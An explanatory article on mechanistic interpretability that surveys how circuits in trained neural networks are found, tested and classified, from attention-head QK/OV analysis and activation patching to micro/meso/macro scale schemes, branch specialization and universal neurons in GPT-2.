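# Classifying the circuits inside trained neural networks by scale and by recurring motif

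## What a circuit is and how researchers find one

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a curved line in a photograph or picking which of two names should come next in a sentence. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by the calculations inside it. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training objective, but nobody writes the algorithm that the network learns, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They have done this for a fair number of small behaviours and have begun to sort the circuits by scale, meaning how much of the network takes part, and by motif, meaning a pattern that appears in many different circuits.

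### Neurons, layers and transformers

The smallest unit of a network, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer, called its activations, are the inputs of the next. A neuron excites a neuron in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network's outputs fit the training data.

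Many image networks use convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a neuron responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. This also helps researchers, because the weights between two neurons form a small grid, such as five by five numbers, that can be viewed as a picture.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), which consists of ordinary neurons and works on each position separately. Both compute something from the stream and add the result back in. After $L$ layers the stream is therefore a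 plain sum:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

Here $x^0$ is the original token vector. A last matrix converts the final stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. The sum is what makes transformers tractable: a researcher can take any single term and ask how much it contributed to the prediction. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each block reads it. Researchers usually fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights and ignore the rest.)

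### The two halves of an attention head

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model on which much circuit research has drawn, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn the stream $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

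$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. A language model that predicts the next token allows only $j \le i$, so no position receives information from later text. The head then mixes the values in these proportions and projects the result back into the stream with its fourth matrix, $W_O$:

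$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

An attention head has two parts. The QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what it copies or transforms from those positions. If one holds the attention weights fixed, everything else the head does is linear, and so easy to analyse.

The split between the QK and OV circuits affects a model's behaviour. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit links "keep" to the current word ("in" or "at"), the OV circuit links "keep" to the next word ("mind" or "bay"), and a single head cannot store a link among all three.

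In a model with more than one layer, attention heads can compose, meaning that the output of an earlier head changes the queries, keys or values of a later one. Induction, in which a pair of heads continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, depends on composition.

### Features, circuits and universality

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image models by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. It makes three claims and describes them as speculative.

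1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a layer, that is, as a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. Sometimes the direction is just one neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network: a set of features plus the weighted edges that run between them in the original network. Many of the circuits in the essay have fewer than a dozen features.
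3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

The essay compares its three claims with the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology while the third was badly wrong. The comparison is apt because the evidence for the essay's claims is uneven. Olah and colleagues offer seven separate arguments for features such as curve detectors, including a version of the detector whose weights they set by hand and which behaves much like the original. The second claim, about circuits, can at least be refuted, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. The evidence for universality was only anecdotal and came from a couple of low-level features that recurred across several image models.

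The definition of a circuit has also loosened since. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. The nodes of their circuit were attention heads, which they note is coarser than a graph of features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept both kinds of node in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They also separate two research programmes. In one, researchers look for the components behind a whole capability, represented by a dataset of examples. In the other, they follow features through the network on a single prompt. Two researchers can therefore study the same behaviour in the same model and produce graphs with different kinds of node, which matters for any attempt to classify circuits.

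### Why single neurons are often the wrong unit

Many neurons respond to more than one feature. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, with no property common to all three. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to read because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. In InceptionV1, for example, a clean car detector in one layer feeds into the next layer, where the car feature is spread across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Superposition is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions can contain only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially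 many that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but this does little harm when they rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs.

Bereska and Gavves (2024) illustrate the trade-off in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* with a toy model that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and tries to recover them with $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The more often each feature is absent, the more features the network packs into the same space. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own, and noise during training may be another cause.

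If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's activations $h$ from a large dictionary of candidate features:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b), \qquad h \approx Dz$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $z$ records how strongly each is active. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding $h$ and the total activity in $z$, so only a few features are active at a time. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of an MLP block from its input instead of rebuilding one set of activations. Its features therefore represent the block's computation, which is what a circuit should describe.

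Neither tool gives a definitive list of features. According to Barez and colleagues, two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, although broader clusters of meaning are more stable. A feature can also miss cases it appears to cover. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A taxonomy based on individual features inherits these problems.

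### Testing a proposed circuit

A graph of plausible-looking parts proves little until researchers intervene on those parts. The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's output to see what breaks. The simplest way to do this is to set the output to zero, but later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces each output with its average over a set of similar inputs. Their test sentences had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They computed the averages over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which preserved information about the grammar while removing information about which name appears twice.

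Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, then on an altered prompt, and then a third time on one of the two with a single component's activation copied over from the other. If $M$ measures performance on the task, the effect of a component $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde h_S$ the borrowed activation. Copying from the altered prompt into the good one shows whether the component is needed; copying the other way shows whether it can rescue the answer. Path patching does the same for one connection instead of the component's whole output, so it can tell a direct influence from one that runs through other heads.

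Patching every connection by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. ACDC works backwards from the output, deleting each connection whose patching changes the result by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, which is far faster but only approximate. Results from either method need controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches the circuit's heads from a prompt with the same rule but unrelated tokens, and separately patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. An effect counts as evidence for the circuit only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

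Researchers then measure how much of the behaviour a complete candidate circuit accounts for. Wang and colleagues proposed measures that later work has adopted and modified. Let $F(C)$ be the average amount by which the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's when everything outside circuit $C$ is mean-ablated, and let $F(M)$ be the same average for the full model. The faithfulness criterion is that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. For their circuit of 26 heads, the difference was 0.46 and $F(M)$ was 3.56, so the circuit retained 87 per cent of the model's performance.

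A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score and still miss half the mechanism. This happens when a model runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough to produce the answer, and a researcher finds only one. A second criterion, completeness, therefore requires the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ to keep behaving alike when the same components are removed from both: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit has too many subsets to check them all. The gap stayed small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but it reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire score, when they searched for the most damaging subsets. A third criterion, minimality, requires every component in the circuit to contribute something.

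Faithfulness seems to be the easy test to pass. A circuit with fewer heads came within 0.1 of the full model, but random removals then showed that it was incomplete. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and that it is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of the features active on one prompt and the estimated influence of each on the others and on the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build one by replacing a model's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. They hold the attention weights fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activity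 of $s$ times the weight between them, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows three paths to the answer. Each starts at one of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and passes through features for saying that word's first letter. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

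Such a graph is an imperfect account of how the original model computes its output. With the replacement features alone, and no correction for their errors, an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that make the match exact on the prompt under study, but an exact match in output does not guarantee the same mechanism. They check the mechanism by changing individual features in the original model, and the results mostly agree with the graphs. A larger gap is that the graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do (the QK side), because the method freezes the attention weights and traces only what moves between positions (the OV side).

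### What a classification is for

All this is a lot of work for one behaviour in one model, which is the main practical reason to classify circuits. Biologists who study gene networks look for motifs, small patterns that recur in many networks, because understanding a pattern once helps wherever it occurs. Olah and colleagues hoped to find motifs in artificial networks too, and suggested that they might eventually matter more than individual circuits. A researcher studying a new model could start from a known class, predict which components should be present and what patching them should do, and focus on whatever doesn't fit.

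Whether a classification of circuits carries over from one network to another depends on universality, which has a strong and a weak version. Strong universality is the claim that separately trained networks form the same features and circuits. If it holds, something like a periodic table is possible, and researchers could work out an entry in one model and look it up for the next. Weak universality is the claim that networks follow the same general principles but differ in the details. In that case, a circuit's class would give researchers a good first guess, but they would still need to test each new network. Barez and colleagues find the weak version better supported and consider much of the evidence for the strong version fragile.

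## Sorting circuits by scale: micro, meso and macro

The most obvious way to sort circuits is by how much of the network they involve. A tutorial series on mechanistic interpretability published online in May 2025 sorts them this way into three levels.

A micro-circuit is the smallest piece of a network that performs a recognisable operation. It consists of a few neurons or features and the direct connections between them. A single MLP neuron is a micro-circuit if its weights align with a combination of input features, so that it activates when that combination is present. A set of weights that copies a feature is also a micro-circuit, and its output is roughly proportional to its input, $f_{\text{out}} \approx c\, f_{\text{in}}$.

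A meso-circuit combines several micro-circuits to do a larger but still local job, and is often one whole architectural unit. The tutorial's main example is a previous-token head, an attention head whose QK circuit picks out the token just before the current one and whose OV circuit copies that token's information forward.

A macro-circuit combines several meso-circuits, often in different layers, into an algorithm that people would recognise as an ability. The induction circuit is an example, and its two heads are in different layers.

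This is one tutorial's scheme, and the field has no agreed standard. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a survey for newcomers, sorts the research by task and research question instead. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah uses similar terms differently. He calls features, parameters and circuits all "microscopic" and reserves "macroscopic" for facts about the whole model, such as how its prediction error falls during training. The induction circuit, which the tutorial classes as macro, is therefore microscopic in Olah's terms.

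### Where the words come from

Neuroscientists used the three terms well before anyone applied them to transformers. In *The Human Connectome*, Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005) proposed a map of all the connections in the human brain and considered three scales for its nodes. At the microscale, the nodes are single neurons, about $10^{11}$ of them with $10^{15}$ connections, which they thought impossible and perhaps unnecessary to trace. At the macroscale, the nodes are brain regions, with perhaps a hundred or more in the cortex. At the mesoscale, the nodes are local groups of neurons, and they proposed using the minicolumn, a thin strand of about 80 to 100 neurons that runs through all the layers of the cortex.

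In the brain, these scales are physical sizes. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* gives them as thousandths of a millimetre for neurons and synapses, tenths of a millimetre for columns and local circuits, and millimetres for regions. Even in the brain, the units are hard to define. Sporns and colleagues noted that neuroscientists had no accepted way to divide the human brain into regions, and no way to match a minicolumn in one brain to its counterpart in another. An artificial network has no lengths to measure, and in an ordinary layer even the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so anyone who applies the terms micro, meso and macro to one needs some other criterion.

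Dean (2017), in *Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation*, defines the mesoscale mainly by what a model explains rather than by size. A microscale model can explain how a cell works without regard to its role in behaviour, and a cognitive model can explain a behaviour without showing how neurons produce it. A mesoscale model has to connect the two by explaining how a network's structure and activity produce useful computation. Dean compares it to the abstractions that let programmers reason about a cache without thinking about transistors. His test is whether the model can use the wiring and some recordings, ideally from close to the senses, to predict the activity of other neurons, ideally including some close to the muscles.

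By that standard, being designed as a unit doesn't make an attention head mesoscale. The 26-head circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small is a better candidate for mesoscale because it connects individual components to a behaviour, but it counts as macro under the tutorial's scheme.

The neurobiologist Liqun Luo orders brain circuits by what they are built from. In a 2021 review, which Stanford HAI's *Modeling AI on the Language of Brain Circuits and Architecture* (2021) summarises, he compares neurons to letters, circuit motifs to words and circuit architectures to sentences. His motifs are small connection patterns such as mutual inhibition, in which two neurons or groups of neurons suppress each other. His architectures are larger arrangements. In topographic mapping, for example, neighbouring units in one layer connect to neighbouring units in the next, much as in a convolutional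 network. In dimensionality expansion a small layer feeds a much larger one, which makes subtle differences between inputs easier to tell apart. (An MLP block does something similar: in GPT-2 small it spreads a stream of 768 numbers over 3,072 neurons.)

Luo complains that AI researchers go straight from letters to whole articles. Gardner (2022), in *Where are the cores in this thing?*, makes nearly the same complaint about Luo, who he thinks jumps from the simplest circuits to the connections between brain regions and skips the range that might be most informative. Gardner asks whether brains rely on a small set of standard "micro- and meso-circuit computations". At a 2019 symposium on the question, 90 per cent of the attendees voted that evolution has probably conserved neural circuits and computations, but Gardner says the data to answer the question don't exist yet. So the meso level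 is poorly understood even in neuroscience, where the term comes from.

### Three measures that can disagree

The tutorial's definitions combine three measures of scale: how many parts a circuit has, how many layers it spans and how complex its function is. All three agree on the textbook examples, but circuits on which they conflict aren't hard to find.

The number of parts is the weakest of the criteria for scale. An induction circuit can have two heads and the name circuit has 26, yet both count as macro. The count also depends on what a researcher treats as a part, since the MLP block in a single layer can count as one unit or as thousands of neurons. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for a range of language tasks at three grains: connections between components, components (heads and MLP blocks), and individual neurons.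 For each pair of tasks, it measures overlap as the number of parts that both circuits contain divided by the number that either contains. The pattern of overlaps for connections was closer to the pattern for components than to the pattern for neurons. The paper's main conclusion held when the grain changed, since the comparisons of components and neurons found no further evidence of a separate region for grammar. Still, a circuit's apparent scale depends partly on the method. Computing limits also restrict which parts can be compared, and the study left out connections between neurons for this reason.

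Function and size come apart as well. The tutorial gives a logical AND as an example of a meso-circuit: a feature that becomes active only when two other features are both active. One neuron is enough for this. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each 0 or 1 and both weights are positive, then

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 - b), \qquad \max(w_1, w_2) \le b < w_1 + w_2$$

is positive only when both features are present. By size that is a micro-circuit. In the other direction, about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. Subject-verb agreement is a whole grammatical skill, which sounds macro, but no node in that circuit is larger than a neuron.

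Treating a head as the standard meso-circuit also assumes that the network is a transformer. A typical convolutional network has no attention heads, and a simple recurrent network can run a long algorithm within a single layer by reapplying that layer over many time steps. Even in transformers, the interpretability company Goodfire points out, heads and whole layers, like neurons, don't always correspond to individual computations that people can interpret. One head may contain several unrelated circuits, or a single circuit may be spread across several heads.

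The scheme is most consistent if the architecture alone decides the level. A circuit is then micro if it consists of a few neurons or features, meso if it occupies one architectural unit, and macro if it needs several units working together.

| Level | Example | What puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | One MLP neuron that detects a pattern | A single neuron and its incoming weights do the whole job |
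| Meso | A previous-token head | The job takes one complete attention head, with both its QK and its OV circuit |
| Macro | The induction circuit | Two heads in different layers have to work together, the later one using the earlier one's output |

Under this reading, a circuit's level no longer indicates how difficult or important its function is, and levels in two different architectures are only loosely comparable. The hundred-neuron circuit for verb agreement remains hard to classify, since it has too many neurons for micro and no larger units to make it meso or macro.

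### Marr's levels of analysis

Cognitive scientists have a better-known set of three levels, which the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982 and which are easy to mistake for levels of scale. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. The computational level concerns what the machine computes, which is addition. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents numbers and what steps it follows, for instance adding decimal digits from the right and carrying when a column's sum is too large for one digit. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as gears or silicon chips.

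All three levels describe the whole cash register, and none covers a larger piece of it than the others. Likewise, a single neuron that computes AND has a function, a procedure and a physical form, and so does a circuit of 26 heads. He and colleagues make one claim about grammar at each level: the model can complete sentences grammatically (function); it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb (procedure); and a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number (physical form).

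The two schemes are easy to confuse because the tutorial describes macro-circuits partly by the algorithms they run. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts induction heads at Marr's implementation level, while the tutorial classes the induction circuit as a macro-circuit. These classifications are compatible because "find an earlier occurrence of this token and copy what came next" is an algorithm, and a pair of heads is one way to implement it. A different circuit could follow the same rule, and the two would then match at Marr's algorithmic level but differ at the implementation level.

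Work at the computational level need not involve circuits. Ku and colleagues describe research in which investigators inferred from the training objective, predicting the next token, that language models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29.

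For a trained network, the algorithmic level is the hard one to describe. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without some interpretation of the network, Marr's levels apply only trivially, because the representations are just its vectors and the algorithm is just the calculation that turns an input into an output. Circuit research can provide a more useful description, but only if researchers also work out what procedure the circuit's parts carry out. He et al. find that much of the existing work focuses on implementation, less on algorithms, and relatively little on the computational level.

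### Structures larger than a circuit

The three-level scheme stops at macro-circuits, but researchers have found larger patterns, mostly in image models. Several are described in the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) compare most circuit research to studying "tiny little veins" and ask whether a neural network has anything like a heart or a respiratory system. The thread's term for patterns on that scale is "structural phenomena". Olah distinguishes them from motifs, which are low-level patterns, and from universality.

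Branch specialization occurs in networks whose layers split into parallel branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had two branches in its first layers because its designers trained it on two processors. Detectors for black-and-white stripes and edges formed in one branch, and detectors for broad patches of colour in the other. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related features sit in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. Voss and colleagues put the probability of this by chance at less than 1 in $10^{20}$. That branch uses larger convolutions than its neighbours, which might suit curves, but the corresponding branch in the previous layer has convolutions of the same size and specialises in colour, with no curve detectors.

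Their proposed explanation is a feedback loop in training, in which the early part of a branch learns features that the later part can use, and the later part learns to use the features available. The AlexNet split reappeared when they retrained the network, gave other architectures two branches, or trained on a different set of photographs. To look for the same division in networks without branches, they applied singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the strengths of the connections between the first two layers of InceptionV1, ignoring whether each was positive or negative. The largest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, so branches may expose a grouping that forms anyway.

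This evidence is not enough to call a branch a "brain region". *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) finds that dividing a network into modules does not guarantee that the modules specialise. Its requirements for a functional module include that it should respond only to certain kinds of input and that damage to one module should leave the others working. The InceptionV1 counts are relevant to the first requirement because they show where features are, but they don't show what would happen if a branch were removed.

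Weight banding is a uniform pattern across an entire layer, in which no individual weight looks unusual. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found that the weights in the last convolutional layer of many image models form horizontal stripes. The affected models use global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image and so discards its location. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard.

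Two experiments tested this. Rotating all the training images by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical, so the pattern depends on the images and is not a numerical accident. Removing the pooling step from a simplified network made the stripes disappear. Both results held in InceptionV1 and ResNet50. In VGG19, the stripes turned with the images but remained without pooling, so pooling cannot be the whole explanation.

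Weight banding does not clearly belong to any of the three levels. It covers more neurons than most macro-circuits but stays within one layer, and it is a pattern in how that layer's weights are arranged, with no sequence of steps to trace.

Comparable structures have been harder to find in language models, which Olah attributes to superposition. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) partly avoids this problem by studying the features that sparse autoencoders find, and it sorts their arrangement into three scales of its own. The smallest, "atomic", consists of parallelograms among a few features, like the one linking man, woman, king and queen. At the intermediate "brain" scale, features for related subjects cluster together, with mathematics and code forming a lobe. The largest, "galaxy", is the shape of the whole cloud of features. These scales describe how features are arranged, using the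 distance between features in place of the physical distance used in neuroscience, but two features can be close together without belonging to the same circuit.

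## The smallest circuits: neurons and small groups of features

A micro-circuit can perform elementary logic with only a few weights, a sum and a threshold. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal to 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. If both weights are 1, the neuron's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - b)$, and the threshold $b$ alone determines the operation. The neuron computes OR when $b = 0.5$ and AND when $b = 1.5$. Changing the second weight to −1 and setting $b$ to 0 gives inhibition, in which the presence of $f_2$ prevents $f_1$ from activating the neuron.

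| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | OR: $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-0.5)$ | AND: $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-1.5)$ | Inhibition: $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1-f_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With other positive weights, the earlier condition for AND, $\max(w_1, w_2) \le b < w_1 + w_2$, still applies. OR requires $0 \le b < \min(w_1, w_2)$. The upper limit lets either input activate the neuron on its own, and the lower limit keeps the output at zero when both inputs are absent. With $b = -0.5$, for instance, the neuron would output 0.5 even with neither input present.

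Inhibition can be partial. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 f_1 - v f_2 - b)$, the second feature silences the neuron completely if $v \ge w_1 - b$, and a smaller $v$ only weakens the response. A neuron with only negative weights can still be active if its threshold is also negative: $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - f_1 - f_2)$ is active only when both features are absent. The image classifier InceptionV1 contains an example, a black-and-white detector. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it responds where there is no colour.

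This logic is approximate because real features vary in strength. If $f_1$ has strength 2 and $f_2$ is absent, the AND neuron in the table outputs 0.5, the same as when both are present at normal strength. AND also becomes fragile with many inputs. With ten inputs of weight 1, the threshold must lie between 9 and 10, so the neuron outputs 0 if every input is a tenth weaker than normal.

Copying needs no threshold. A matrix $W$ copies a feature with direction $d$ if $Wd \approx c\,d$ for some number $c$, and an attention head's OV circuit can do this from one token position to another. An MLP neuron can do something similar within a single position. If it reads a direction $d$ of length 1 and writes $c\,d$ back, it changes the feature's strength in the residual stream from $a > 0$ to $(1+c)\,a$. The neuron amplifies the feature if $c$ is positive and erases it if $c = -1$.

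### Neuron families in an image model

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" (2020) catalogues the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers. It bases its account of what each neuron detects on images that activate the neuron strongly and on the neuron's weights to and from neighbouring layers. It then groups neurons that detect the same thing in different orientations or colours.

The groups become more varied with depth. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85 per cent of first-layer neurons detect either lines or contrasting colours. Some second-layer neurons detect edges regardless of which side is darker, because they combine the outputs of opposite detectors. About a quarter of third-layer neurons detect longer lines, and others in that layer are the first to detect small curves and corners. The fourth layer detects circles and triangles. The fifth detects spirals,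 parted fur, boundaries between objects and, crudely, very small heads.

Some families were unexpected, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture on one side gives way to smooth texture on the other. *Zoom In* discussed these neurons before *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examined them in detail. They make sense given the next layer, where boundary detectors use them as one cue among several and mostly ignore which side has the fine texture.

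The researchers who sorted the neurons into families call the families ad hoc. They suspect that some are real groupings and others are just convenient. They also say that some neurons were studied in enough depth to fill an article, while others were studied for only a few minutes. Automatic labelling has problems too. It matched one neuron most closely with cats, but the neuron seems to detect whiskers that point left.

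Many of the families also appear in other image models, which is the main evidence that they are more than a convenient way to sort neurons. A list of neurons may still leave features out. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search the same five layers for curve detectors that the original catalogue lacked. Each autoencoder's dictionary had two to eight times as many entries as its layer had neurons.

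### Which neurons recur between training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) chose which neurons to catalogue by checking which ones recurred across five GPT-2 models. They expected recurring neurons to be more likely to have a single clear meaning. The models had the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights.

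For every neuron in one copy, they recorded its activity over 100 million tokens and found the neuron in each of the other copies whose activity correlated with it most. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation is bound to arise by chance. They therefore repeated the search after applying an approximately random rotation to each layer's activations, which mixes the neurons together but keeps most of the layer's information. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two results, averaged over the other copies $M$:

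$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a rotated one. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27 per cent) passed. The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. The models being compared differed only in their starting weights, which is about the smallest change one can make to a model, so a dictionary of individual neurons probably won't carry over well from one model to another.

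The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and the share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) similarly compared five copies of GPT-2 small in pairs, using 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.33 per cent of neurons were universal at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71 per cent at 0.5 and 2.41 per cent at 0.6. Most of the matches form early. At the 0.5 cut-off, 4.74 per cent of neurons were already universal a quarter of the way through training. Over 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

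Nandan and colleagues also found that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the other neurons changed them very little. If this is right, GPT-2 small barely needs 94 per cent of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe without a replication. Removing universal neurons did by far the most damage in the first layer.

To sort the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label $y$, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural", and measures how much of the variance in the neuron's activity $v$ the label explains:

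$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the label. The score is 1 if the label predicts the activity perfectly and 0 if it is irrelevant. Most of the neurons they could identify belong to a handful of families.

| Family | Active when | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | The current token is a particular word or part of a word | The most common family, mostly in the first two layers |
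| Alphabet | The token is a particular letter or, more weakly, starts with it | A type of unigram neuron, found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous-token | The token before has some property, such as containing a comma | Most often in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0 |
| Position | The token is at a certain distance from the start of the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | The token is, for example, a plural, a negation or a certain verb form | Spread through the whole network |
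| Semantic | The text concerns a topic, such as medicine or places in Canada | The hardest family to test automatically |

Previous-token neurons show that the same function can appear at two scales, since some whole attention heads also specialise in the previous token. They make ablation results harder to interpret, because removing one route for a piece of information may leave another intact.

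Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, but their weights are rarely identical, so the duplication may be less wasteful than it looks. The near-duplicates may respond to the same common feature while each also responds to different rare ones. Or each may make its own errors, which partly cancel when later layers add the outputs together.

### Neurons that act on the prediction

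In the later layers, what a neuron does to the output is often easier to describe than what activates it. Multiplying its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ by the model's final matrix $W_U$ gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues found three common shapes in these lists:

- A prediction neuron raises a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves the rest almost unchanged.
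- A suppression neuron lowers such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- A partition neuron splits the vocabulary, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't.

Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. This pattern appeared in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These roles therefore recur far more reliably than individual neurons do, which is encouraging for cataloguing neurons by role.

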